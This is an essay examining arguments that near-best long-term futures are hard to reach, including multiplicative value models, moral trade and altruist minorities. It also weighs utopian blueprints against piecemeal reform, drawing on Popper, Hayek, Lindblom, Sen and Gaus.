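In some possible futures, competition stays within limits, nobody seizes control, and people become very rich and get most of what they want for themselves. The common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, is one of these. Near-term aims could plausibly lead there, since nearly everyone alive would gain along the way. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even such a world could miss most of the value people could have achieved, and that its inhabitants might never notice.

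*No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. Whether the ship arrives depends on the size of the island, which is the subject of that paper, and on how well the crew can steer, which is the subject of *Convergence and Compromise*.

### Mistakes a happy world could make

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. Others add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and still others think a life goes well if the person gets what she wants. The dispute makes little practical difference today, because money, schooling and health help people on all these accounts.

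A civilisation that could design new kinds of mind would have to choose which kinds to create. It might fill a galaxy with minds that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody. That could be close to ideal if hedonists are right that only bliss matters, and nearly worthless if they are wrong. If they are right, a galaxy of scholars and friends might be a similar waste.

People may also create conscious computer programs in enormous numbers. If the law treats these programs as property, their lives may be much worse than they could have been. If each program gets a vote, they may soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if there is something especially valuable about human aims. It is similarly hard to decide who should get distant star systems. Under first come, first served, they would go to whoever was most willing to grab them, while under equal shares many would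 go to people who would waste them. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave all the star systems untouched.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know the right answers, but they think most of these choices have no safe option, meaning one that is acceptable on every reasonable moral view. They also point out that the present world is badly flawed according to most moral views. An opponent of abortion, an environmentalist and a socialist would each say so, for different reasons. Although these people can't all be right about what matters most, their complaints suggest that a world nobody has steered towards a particular moral view will usually disappoint the people who hold it.

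### Multiplying instead of adding

Suppose the value of the future depends on ten matters of this kind, and a society gets each of them 80% right. If value is the average of the ten scores, the society achieves 80% of the possible value. If value is their product, it achieves 0.8^10, or about 11%. In that case, it would have to score 93% on every matter to reach half of the possible value, and 99% to reach nine-tenths.

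One very low score can do even more damage. MacAskill (2025), in the collected essays *Better Futures*, gives the example of scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be about 0.71.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a case in which chance sets a future's scores on five matters. Each score is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the future's value is the product of the five. The average score is 0.5, but the expected product is only 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others has a value of 0.034. A best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, would have a value of about 0.64, and only about one future in 160 would achieve at least half of that.

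Multiplying makes sense when one thing determines how much another is worth. The total happiness of a population is the number of people times their average happiness, so a trillion people who feel nothing add up to no happiness. Variety may work the same way, if a trillion identical happy lives are worth little more than one.

But many good and bad things don't depend on each other like this. The suffering of a farmer's hens is a separate evil that we should subtract from the good, and it doesn't make his friendships worth less. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a person's life, in which chronic pain or severe depression can spoil a great deal even if everything else goes well. That seems true, but it would be odd to claim that chronic pain usually removes 97% of a life's value.

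The result also depends on how one divides up the matters. If a matter that scores 80% is split into two parts with equal scores, each part must score about 89% to leave the product unchanged. So one can't choose the number of matters, such as ten, independently of a plausible score for each, such as 80%. The model explains how a future that looks very good could lose most of its value, but it can't be used to estimate how likely this is.

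Much also depends on whether the scores are independent. Suppose each of ten issues has an 80% chance of going perfectly and otherwise ruins everything. If they are independent, the chance that all ten go well is 11%. If they all depend on one thing, such as whether people can reason together honestly, the chance is 80%.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, pointed out that under the model, if value depends on a great many factors, fixing one achieves little because the others will still go wrong. MacAskill accepted this for a hundred factors but not necessarily for five, and added that people could try to improve all the factors together.

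The model also cannot represent a future worse than nothing, because its scores never fall below zero. James Brobin, questioning Moorhouse in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, expected future people to be so different from us that the future would be neutral on average. Moorhouse agreed that the essays leave out negative futures, but said that he and MacAskill did this to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely. The omission matters because if average wellbeing is negative, a larger population makes the future worse, so helping civilisation to grow could do harm.

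### Whether value levels off

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't need the product model. It concerns how much more good people could do with more resources, such as energy or whole galaxies. On linear views, twice the resources can produce twice the value. One such view is that the value of the world is the sum of everyone's happiness. On bounded views, value levels off as resources grow and never exceeds a certain limit.

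On linear views, a future achieves most of the possible value only if people settle most of the galaxies they could reach and use them in almost exactly the right way. People could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. And if the best use of a star produces a hundred times as much value as a typical good use, a universe full of typical good uses achieves only 1% of the possible value.

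Moorhouse and MacAskill think such large gaps are likely, partly because human experiences already differ a lot in intensity. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They call such surveys preliminary. People's memories are also weak evidence about what very different minds might feel.

Some bounded views are just as demanding. Suppose the value of the whole universe levels off as good things are added to it, and the universe contains a million other civilisations as large as ours could become. We could increase the total amount of good things by only about a millionth. A smooth curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch, so the last galaxy we settled would add almost as much value as the first.

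Now suppose that only the value of humanity's own contribution levels off. Let one unit of good be a common-sense utopia, and let x units have the value

f(x) = x / (1 + x)

One utopia then has a value of 0.5 and ten have a value of 0.91, but no number of them can reach 1. This view looks much easier to satisfy, but a great deal depends on how it treats bad things. If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately, a future with ten units of good and one of bad is worth 0.91 − 0.5, or 0.41, while a future with five units of good and none of bad is worth 0.83. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the first future has nine units left and a value of 0.90, so it is better than the second.

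If we count good and bad separately, a civilisation that settles every star within reach can lose half of the possible value by getting just one star system wrong out of about ten billion trillion. If we subtract the bad from the good first, one bad system makes no noticeable difference, and a wide range of futures can achieve most of the possible value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe that we should first subtract the bad from the good. Suppose a million galaxies of happiness balance a million galaxies of misery, so the total is zero. If people then build one common-sense utopia around one star, the value jumps to 0.5. A commenter on the summary suggested avoiding this by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. The extra star would then hardly matter, because the average would still be close to zero. A reply credited this idea to Yew-Kwang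 Ng and mentioned other problems with it. In the commenter's version, there is no limit on how bad a future can be, but there is one on how good it can be, so even a modest risk of a terrible future could make early extinction look preferable.

So the target is small on linear views and on most bounded ones, but large if humanity's contribution levels off early and good can make up for bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this exception as a narrow and implausible group of views. But we can't work out how likely each type of theory is to be true by counting the types. Someone who feels sure that the common-sense utopia is nearly ideal may reasonably trust that judgement more than any formula.

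Someone who is unsure which view is right might try to average them. Suppose she gives a third of her confidence to a linear view, on which the utopia is worth almost nothing, and a third to each of two bounded views, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia would count as "mostly great".

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this method assumes that the best feasible future is equally important on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone who learned this would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight when comparing options on a familiar scale. The methods they find more plausible give the linear view more influence, but they don't draw a strong conclusion.

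### Objections to comparing with the best

In the same discussion, a commenter asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. If a few of those are vastly better than the rest, even a future at the 99.99th percentile may fall far short of the best. The commenter also doubted that extinction has a single value that could serve as zero, because a violent end would be worse than nothing and a painless end after a million happy years would be much better. MacAskill and Moorhouse could answer both points by defining their terms more carefully.

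People who reject the gambles that define the percentages are harder to answer. Most people would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. The summary says that its own side's intuitions also strongly favour the utopia, but concludes that those intuitions are mistaken. One could equally conclude that something is wrong with the theory. MacAskill himself does not want people to abandon common sense whenever an abstract argument recommends something that seems harmful.

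Other critics reject the idea that more good lives always make the world better. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, imagines a world of 100 people with a happiness of 100 each, or 10,000 in total. Doubling everyone's happiness would raise the total to 20,000, while adding 20,000 people with a happiness of only 1 each would raise it to 30,000. Anyone who judges by total happiness must prefer the second option, though it does nothing for the original 100 people.

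If that seems wrong, one may also doubt that an empty galaxy is a loss, since nobody lives there to miss anything. On this view, ordinary good lives on one planet could be enough, so many more futures would be good enough, but not all. A society could still mistreat its animals and digital workers, who would exist and be worse off.

Rafael, a participant in the thread with Moorhouse, accepted that the target is small but doubted that people should aim at it. He thought they would probably miss, so he would rather improve the ship than head for the island. Moorhouse replied that he didn't want anyone to stake everything on the best outcome, for example by giving all power to one ruler and hoping he chose well. He hoped the two approaches would usually lead to similar recommendations.

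### What self-interest would leave out

If near-best futures are rare, people are extremely unlikely to reach one without something guiding them. Forethought points out that something other than intention can do this. Wings evolved more than once without any animal trying to invent flight, and sailors who care only about their wages can still bring a ship to the right island. The world grew richer in a similar way, because both sides of a trade can gain.

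Forethought describes conditions under which wellbeing might grow in the same way. The value of the future would have to be the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and people who had the best experiences would have to be able to recognize those experiences as good. People looking after themselves might then all end up seeking the same wonderful experiences, and the total value could be close to the best possible.

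But those experiences would also have to be available to the people looking for them. A bat can't learn what it is like to be a human without ceasing to be a bat, and the best experiences may belong to minds as different from ours as ours are from a bat's. People could then create such minds, but they wouldn't do so for their own benefit.

Self-interest also gives people no reason to create a happy person whose life wouldn't benefit anyone else. The American birth rate fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. Forethought estimates that if it hadn't, the United States would now have over a billion people. On a view that counts additional happy lives as a gain, the move to smaller families may have been an enormous loss, though few people see it that way.

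The neglect of beings who can't bargain is harder to dismiss. Oppressed groups have often won better treatment by protesting and striking, but the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter every day can do neither. Digital servants might be able to speak for themselves, but their makers could design them never to complain. Owners would gain from creating such servants even if the servants had poor lives.

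Some things, such as wild nature or beauty, may also be valuable without being good for anyone in particular. If equality is one of them, making rich people happier could make the world worse. So a bargain that benefits everyone who takes part can still reduce total value.

People can also be mistaken about what is good for them. Money is obviously useful, so people who try to get rich know what they are pursuing, but it is much less obvious what makes a life go best. If hedonism is true, the best thing a person could do for herself might be to become a machine for producing pleasant experiences, which many people would refuse to do.

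People will create some valuable things as a means to other ends. Almost any ambitious plan requires knowledge and engineering, which may be good in themselves. But a person who buys books because they are useful will own far fewer than one who wants as many as possible. Forethought concludes that self-interest could produce a future much better than the present, but probably not one with most of the possible value.

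### Why most people may never agree

It would help if most people came to recognise what was best and wanted to bring it about. People already agree widely on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement doesn't show that people would agree on what is best. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

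Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church long endorsed polygamy, but the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Billionaires own about $16 trillion in total. At a return of 5%, this earns them $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that becoming much richer doesn't lead people to spend most of their money on others, even though having less use for each extra dollar might make them more generous.

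Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they can, the true ones may be so strange that people refuse to act on them or prefer not to learn them. If they can't, there may be nothing to lead people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Even two hedonists could disagree about which experiences are best. Forethought therefore doubts that most people will come to aim at the same good, and is more hopeful that a minority will.

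### How much a small minority could do

Christiano claims that altruists with 1% of the world's resources could produce most of its value, because he thinks they would get many times more value from the same resources than self-interested people would. People who care only about themselves have little reason to create as many happy people as they could, or to make sure that new people have the kind of minds that enjoy life. The result could be as joyless as the efficient societies Bostrom described.

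Suppose altruists control 1% of the resources and get 1,000 times as much value from a given amount as everyone else does. They would produce 10 units of value, while everyone else would produce 0.99 from the other 99%, so altruists would produce 91% of the total. With 1% of the resources, altruists produce most of the value whenever they are more than 99 times as productive as everyone else.

If altruists had used all the resources, they would have produced 1,000 units, but the actual total is about 11. A few altruists can therefore create most of a world's value even though that world has only 1.1% of the value it could have had. Christiano's claim would also be false on the view that ordinary, self-interested lives are nearly as good as any others.

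### Trading between moral views

A minority could achieve more if it could persuade others to use their resources differently. *Moral trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges after which both sides believe the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral trade*, Greg cares a great deal about whether Paul eats meat, and Paul cares a great deal about whether Greg gives money to fight poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian, and Greg agrees to give 1% of his income.

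Suppose 1% of Greg's income is $400 a year. He would pay up to $1,000 a year for Paul to stop eating meat, and Paul would stop if at least $250 a year went to poor people. Any donation between $250 and $1,000 makes the bargain worthwhile for both, so $400 would work. If Greg were willing to pay only $200, they couldn't agree.

People do make such bargains. Kaufman (2015), in *Ethics trading*, describes a vegan friend who misses cheese. Kaufman sometimes skips meat he would otherwise have eaten, and in return the friend eats some cheese.

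Through trade, a small group could get almost everything it wants. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep our galaxy and let the minority have the other 20 billion galaxies. Both groups would then consider the future almost as good as it could be. Forethought thinks this kind of trade is the most realistic path to a near-best future, even if only a small minority aims at the good.

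But Greg and Paul have to trust each other. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) raises the problem of whether people will keep their promises. Greg also needs to know that Paul wasn't going to give up meat anyway. Advanced technology might make promises easier to enforce, but both sides must also want compatible things. Someone who wants bliss and someone who wants wisdom could create people who have both. Two people who each want every galaxy used to worship a different god have little to offer each other, although their values look similar.

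Forethought guesses that if one person in 100 is an altruist, altruists might make up about one in ten of the people with unlimited wants. If people with limited wants were satisfied with little and sold the rest of their resources, altruists might end up with roughly a tenth of all resources. They might still disagree with one another, and their share would be smaller if great wealth gave many other people unlimited wants.

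Trade can help chickens only if someone with something to trade cares about them. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will. Someone could also demand concessions by threatening to create what others most hate. If even a small share of resources went into carrying out such threats, most of the future's value could be lost.

### From under 1% to between 5% and 10%

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments about agreement and trade later moved him closer to 10%, and after studying them in more depth he settled on 5% to 10%. These figures are his judgement, and there is no record of past long-run futures to check them against.

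An expected value of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best feasible future and a 93% chance of one worth almost nothing, so it doesn't imply that the future will probably be 7% as good as the best.

MacAskill uses such figures to compare two goals. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and the future will be 10% as good as it could be if it does. Removing the risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. With figures of 95% and 5%, the ratio would be 361, and with 99% and 1%, about 9,800. So modest changes in two guesses can change the ratio more than a hundredfold. The comparison also assumes that people could solve each problem completely. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that improving surviving futures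 may be much harder than preventing catastrophes.

Including negative futures could change the estimate. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering four to ten times as much weight as happiness, though he expects people to create suffering less often than they miss chances to create something good. If suffering has five times the weight, a 2% chance of a future with as much suffering as the best future has happiness would cancel out a 10% chance of the best future.

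## Ideal blueprints and step-by-step improvement

If near-best futures are rare and people pursuing their own interests will probably miss them, the obvious remedy is to work out what a very good society would be like and then build it. This is the blueprint approach, or utopianism. Supporters of the piecemeal approach would rather fix the most urgent present problems one by one, without a picture of the final society.

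### Why reformers might need a picture of the goal

In *Utopia and Violence*, the philosopher Karl Popper carefully set out the argument for blueprints before attacking it. On this argument, an action is rational if it makes the best use of the available means to some end, so we can judge a political action only if we know its end. A new school or a lower tax is only a means to something else. We must therefore decide what kind of state would be best before we choose the steps that lead to it. Popper thought that many people who accept this reasoning would be astonished to be called utopians.

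John Rawls gave a more modest version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he separated ideal theory from non-ideal theory. Ideal theory concerns which principles should govern a society in reasonably favourable conditions whose members nearly all comply with them. Non-ideal theory deals with existing injustice, crime and poverty. Rawls agreed that these problems were more pressing, but he thought that only ideal theory could give people a systematic grasp of them. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he added that without at least an outline of the ideal, there is no aim by which to answer the questions of non-ideal theory.

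Reformers can use Rawls's ideal to set priorities. He ranked equal basic liberties first, then fair opportunity, and then the rule that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Someone who accepts this order will normally treat the denial of the vote as more urgent than an unfair tax, even if the tax costs people more.

The philosopher A. John Simmons defended Rawls in 2010 by pointing out that a gain in justice today can make a larger gain harder to reach. US health insurance may be an example. In the 1940s, employers began to insure large numbers of workers, which helped people who had had no insurance. But those workers had less reason to support a public scheme for everyone, and employers and insurers had more to lose from one. A reformer who wanted universal insurance but looked only one step ahead could have welcomed each new company plan and ended up further from her goal.

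The future people aim for can also change what they should do first. *What if AI development goes well*, an essay defending ideal theories of AI governance, compares two attractive futures. In one, machines do the dull work and people keep the jobs that call for empathy or judgement. In the other, machines do all the work and people enjoy their leisure. Those who prefer the first should build AI that works alongside people, while those who prefer the second should prepare something like a universal basic income.

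### How people rate descriptions of utopia

A blueprint for an ideal future won't guide many people unless it appeals to them. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky reported that he had looked for appealing descriptions of utopia and found hardly any. He also went to the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where people commonly told him they had come because it was close by. Most of the people he met there were literary scholars, and much of the discussion was about dystopias.

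Before the conference, Karnofsky had several hundred people, recruited through an online service called Positly, rate descriptions of utopias on a five-point scale. He took some of the descriptions from existing writings and wrote others himself. Every description averaged below 4. The most popular was of a world where people could do as they liked if they did not interfere with anyone else, and where everyone could afford whatever they wanted and felt happy and fulfilled. Its win surprised Karnofsky, because most of the respondents were on the political left. A utopia built around government did very badly.

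Survey respondents rated single features much higher than whole societies. Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or more. The respondents were volunteers with similar politics, so the survey can't show what humanity wants, and rating a paragraph is very different from living in the place it describes. Still, the gap fits Popper's claim that people can agree more easily on what is wrong than on what an ideal society would be like.

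Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction, and many of their friendships and jokes, from difficulty and conflict. They sound homogeneous because a writer describing daily life has to choose a particular way of living, and most readers would prefer a different one. They sound alien because readers notice the absence of many things they value in their present lives but could not easily list.

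One of Karnofsky's examples is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. Most of these arrangements, taken one at a time, sounded to Karnofsky like improvements on life today. But when he imagined them all together, he pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. A writer can avoid this by promising only freedom and choice, as in the description that won the survey, but then readers find it hard to picture anything.

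*Eutopia is Scary* argues that a better world would make us uncomfortable because it was better. A commenter on the essay about AI governance imagines explaining the modern West to an educated medieval person, who would wonder how a country could keep order without a divinely appointed ruler, or why God had not punished so much moneylending with a plague. So a reader's dislike is weak evidence against a utopia. But this doesn't help the blueprint approach much, because readers who can't trust their dislike lose their main way of telling whether a strange society is a paradise or a tyranny.

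Karnofsky wants people to keep imagining utopias so that they remember how much a catastrophe could destroy, but he does not want anyone to choose one and build it. He expects people to reach a good world through many separate decisions, each of which they can try out before making the next. For example, many people now treat sex about as casually as the characters in *Brave New World* do, but those who prefer monogamy can still have it. The same change sounds horrible when it is applied to everyone at once, as in the novel.

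### Evils that people can point to

Popper's case against blueprints begins with the claim that we cannot choose our ends scientifically. An engineer can use physics to work out how to build a plough or a bomb, but not to decide which to build. People can argue about ends, but argument won't always settle the matter, so two groups with different ideals may disagree as two religions do. If each believes that rational politics requires one agreed goal, each must convert or crush the other.

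This problem gets worse over time, because a new society takes decades to build and people's ideas change along the way. If the builders adopt a new goal halfway, they may find that their earlier sacrifices led away from it, and the same thing can happen again. To keep the goal fixed, they have to silence critics and suppress rival ideals. Popper concluded that even well-meaning utopians end up as tyrants.

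Popper recommended fighting concrete evils instead of pursuing abstract goods. He thought a government should guarantee everyone a minimum income, build hospitals and teach people to read, but leave happiness to private effort. People who suffer from poverty or disease can describe their suffering, so others can check the claims and compare remedies. He also insisted that no generation should be sacrificed for the happiness of later ones. His approach still allowed for ambitious reforms, and he thought an international court and police force could one day restrain aggressive states.

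In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he had also argued that a government learns more by changing one institution at a time. If it changes only unemployment insurance, for example, it can compare the results with what it expected and correct its mistakes. If it changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

Blueprints do not have to be as rigid as Popper feared. *What if AI development goes well* suggests treating an ideal as a possible destination, which people can replace if they think of a better one. Popper would reply that people who keep changing their destination make no overall progress. But this is a serious problem only if the steps have no value until people reach the destination. If a country teaches everyone to read in order to create a perfect democracy, the teaching is still worthwhile even if the country later gives up on that goal.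 Popper's argument is strongest against plans that demand great sacrifices now and bring benefits only at the end.

His own rule also has a gap, because it relies on victims who can say what is wrong or neighbours who can see it. Hens can't tell us what their lives are like, and people who will live in 300 years can't complain about what we are doing to them.

### What planners don't know

Friedrich Hayek's objection to planning would apply even if everyone agreed on the goal. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and never reaches a central office. A shipping agent knows which steamer will sail half-empty next week, and an estate agent knows which buildings will soon be vacant. A planner's statistics leave out such details, many of which will have changed before he reads the report. People can still act on one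 another's knowledge through prices, as the forest's owners did. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise. Few of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

A blueprint detailed enough to run an economy would therefore need information that nobody could assemble. This is less of a problem for a blueprint that contains only general rules, such as Rawls's principles. Hayek wanted to keep ideals of that kind. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), he attributed socialists' influence to their courage to be utopian and urged liberals to offer a utopia of their own.

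Ten years later, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that government officials cannot follow a blueprint even when they try. The textbooks told them to rank their values, survey every possible policy, predict all the consequences and choose the best. For any complicated problem, he argued, this takes more time, information and intelligence than people have. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one.

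Lindblom thought this method was sensible even though it departed from the textbook. People often find out what they value only when they must choose between two actual policies. They can also agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is good. In Congress, liberals supported wider old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, while conservatives hoped it would reduce union demands for private pensions. A debate about the ideal society would have divided them. If a small change goes wrong, officials can usually correct it before it does much harm.

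In *The Technium*, Kevin Kelly (2014) shares this preference for small steps but is more hopeful in tone. Kelly, who helped to launch the magazine *Wired*, calls himself a protopian. In a passage quoted in Haldar's *Technium*, he says he expects each year to be only a tiny amount better than the last, because every new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves. Big Think illustrates his idea with an improvement of 1% a year, which nobody would notice at first. After 70 years the world would be twice as good, and after 300 years about 20 times as good. But this arithmetic holds only if gains last and another small improvement is always available.

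### Comparing mountains without knowing the highest

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can compare alternatives without knowing the ideal. We can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley (Denali) by measuring both, without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world. Similarly, we can know that a country with less famine is more just than it was before, without a theory of perfect justice.

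Sen argued that knowing the ideal would not be enough either. A person who likes red wine best and white wine second may dislike a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. A society that resembles the ideal in more respects may likewise be a worse society. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster had proved a general result of this kind, the theory of the second best, in 1956. If a factory that pollutes a river also has a monopoly, breaking up the monopoly removes one departure from the ideal market. But competition will lower the price and raise output, so more pollution may enter the river, and people may be worse off.

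Simmons answered that knowing which of two lesser peaks is higher settles what we should do only if both lie on equally good routes to the highest. Sen is right that we can compare two societies without knowing the best one, but whether we should always move to the better of the two also depends on where each could lead.

### Seven heights in a row

MacAskill compares the piecemeal approach to a hill-climbing algorithm, a procedure that takes any small step that leads upwards and stops when there is none. Suppose seven possible societies stand in a row, and each differs slightly from its neighbours. Their values are

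2, 4, 5, 3, 2, 6, 9

A walker starts at the left and moves to a neighbouring society only if it is better. She goes from the society worth 2 to the one worth 4, and then to the one worth 5. She stops there because the next is worth only 3, so she never reaches the one worth 9.

With a map, she could do better by crossing the 3 and the 2, then climbing to the 6 and the 9. If each step takes a decade, she would lose 2 units in the first decade and 3 in the second compared with staying at 5, then gain 1 in the third and 4 in the fourth. She would break even after her first decade at the summit and gain 4 units in every decade after that. To find higher ground from the 5, she has to see at least three steps ahead, because the first two steps are lower.

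Lindblom had admitted that officials who use his method may overlook excellent policies only because nothing in past policies suggests them, and the walker at 5 has the same problem.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus replied in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that we know more about societies like our own than about very different ones. We live in one such society and can observe others, but our beliefs about very different societies rest on theories that nobody has tested there. We can therefore judge the next few steps clearly, but not the whole range of possible societies, and any claim to have identified a distant ideal is uncertain.

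Gaus worried most about cases where the clear improvement lies in one direction and the supposed summit in the other. Suppose the walker stands on the 3. She can see the 5 to her left. To her right is the 2 and, according to a philosopher she trusts, the 6 and the 9 beyond it. If she follows the philosopher, she gives up a sure gain for a guess. The tyranny in Gaus's title is that if she always follows him, she may spend her life, and other people's lives, on low ground while a better society is one step away.

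### Ruggedness, sight and the way back

Whether she should follow the philosopher depends partly on how rugged the landscape is. Gaus borrowed a model of this from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Suppose a society has ten institutions, each of which can take one of two forms. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible societies, and each has ten neighbours that differ from it in one institution. If one form of each institution is better regardless of what the others are like, there is only one peak, and reformers who improve one institution at a time will always reach it without needing an ideal.

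At the other extreme, the value of each institution depends so heavily on all the others that neighbouring societies have unrelated values. Each society then has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than all ten of its neighbours, so about 93 of the 1,024 societies will be peaks. Reformers will stop at whichever peak they reach first. But an ideal hardly helps here either, because nobody could find the highest peak without examining all 1,024 societies, and getting near it would bring no benefit. Gaus concluded that ideals can guide us only between these extremes, where small steps may lead to the wrong peak but people can still learn something about distant societies from nearby ones.

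Real institutions are often linked in this way. In 1967 Sweden changed from driving on the left to driving on the right. No series of small improvements could have achieved this, because having a tenth of drivers keep to the right is much worse than having everyone keep to the left. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters chose to stay on the left. The government made the change anyway, in a single night, after years of preparation. It could do so safely because Swedes could already see how driving on the right worked in Norway and Finland.

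Few proposed utopias closely resemble an existing society that people can observe. If the case for one depends on five independent claims about how people would behave there, and each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

Whether a one-in-three chance is good enough depends on whether the walker can turn back. Suppose she is on the 3 again, with 20 steps left. If she goes left, she will have 5 at every step. If she goes right and the philosopher is correct, she will have 2, then 6, then 9 for the remaining 18 steps, for a total 70 units higher than on the left. If he is wrong and she can't leave the 2, her total will be 60 units lower than on the left. She should go right only if his chance of being correct is above 60/130, or about 46%.

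If she can go back, she loses much less by being wrong. If she reaches the 2 and finds no hill beyond it, she returns through the 3 to the 5, and has lost only 5 units. So she should go right if he has at least a 7% chance of being correct. The five claims above would justify the journey only if she could retrace her steps.

This explains a good deal of the disagreement. Popper was thinking of revolutions, which destroy the institutions people would need to go back, while defenders of ideals tend to have in mind proposals that a parliament could repeal. Nobody has measured how rugged the landscape of possible societies is, and it probably varies from one question to another. Small steps may also be harder to reverse than they look. American employers introduced their insurance plans one at a time, and the plans proved very difficult to replace.

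MacAskill objects that the piecemeal approach gives no way to set priorities among several huge problems at once, and his objection is partly about speed. If conditions change faster than people can take a small step and see its result, they lose the main advantage of small steps.

### What each side makes of history

Critics of blueprints can point to disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong's government began in 1958. The government merged China's farms into giant communes and set villagers to making steel. Officials afraid to seem doubtful reported harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Popper's and Hayek's arguments both apply, because suppressing criticism also deprived the planners of information they needed.

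Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania was less brutal but made some of the same mistakes. Between 1973 and 1976, it moved at least five million people into planned villages, where it hoped to provide schools, clinics and clean water. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott described how officials laid out houses in rows along the roads, often far from good fields, and ignored what the farmers knew about their soils. When many people refused to go, soldiers and militia forced them, and food production suffered.

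Defenders of ideals can blame one-party rule for the damage, and they seem to be right. Nobody could vote Mao out, and a country with free newspapers would have learned about the famine much sooner. But Popper argued that people who are certain of a final goal have a motive for getting rid of free newspapers. MacAskill adds that the record of such ideals would be poor even without the atrocities. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, people have described perfect societies that their descendants found dreadful, and there is little reason to expect today's authors to do better.

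Small, voluntary experiments have a milder history. In the 1840s, followers of the French social theorist Charles Fourier founded Ceresco, a community in Wisconsin. Women there could own property, had limited voting rights and received pay for housework. The community dissolved, and historians have generally said that it achieved little for women. In a conference abstract published by the Society for Utopian Studies (2018), Amy Hart argues for looking at what its members did elsewhere. Warren Chase, a founder, argued for married women's property rights at Wisconsin's constitutional conventions, and some of Ceresco's women later joined the women's rights movement. In 1847, voters rejected a draft constitution that included these property rights, but the legislature passed a married women's property law in 1850.

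It is hard to say how much difference Ceresco made, since campaigners in other states won similar laws without a Fourierist community nearby. But it shows that a blueprint can fail as a society and still supply parts that other people use. Some sociologists now look for such parts on purpose. The American Sociological Association (2012) made "real utopias" the theme of its annual meeting and organised 21 panels around proposals for particular institutions. Erik Olin Wright, the sociologist behind the theme, liked to cite the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where residents' assemblies helped to decide the budget. A reform of that size can satisfy Popper's test, because people can see whether it works and abandon it if it doesn't.

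Both sides cite the abolition of slavery as support for their view. Supporters of ideals point out that abolition seemed almost impossible when a few Quakers first demanded it, and that people who looked only for feasible improvements would not have asked for it. Sen replies that the abolitionists saw an intolerable injustice and wanted to end it, and did not need a theory of the perfect society to do so. Popper also recommended working to end specific injustices.

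People can label a distant goal after the fact, calling it the removal of a concrete evil if it succeeded and a utopia if it failed. A better test is whether the goal changed which steps people took. In Britain, the goal of abolition did so to some extent. A law of 1788 limited how many enslaved people a ship could carry, which was an improvement. Some abolitionists worried that regulating the trade would make it look acceptable, a worry that makes sense only for someone looking past the next step. Yet their goal was a single change that anybody could understand, and they could pursue it without agreeing on how people should live once slavery was gone.

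## Aiming at a good intermediate state

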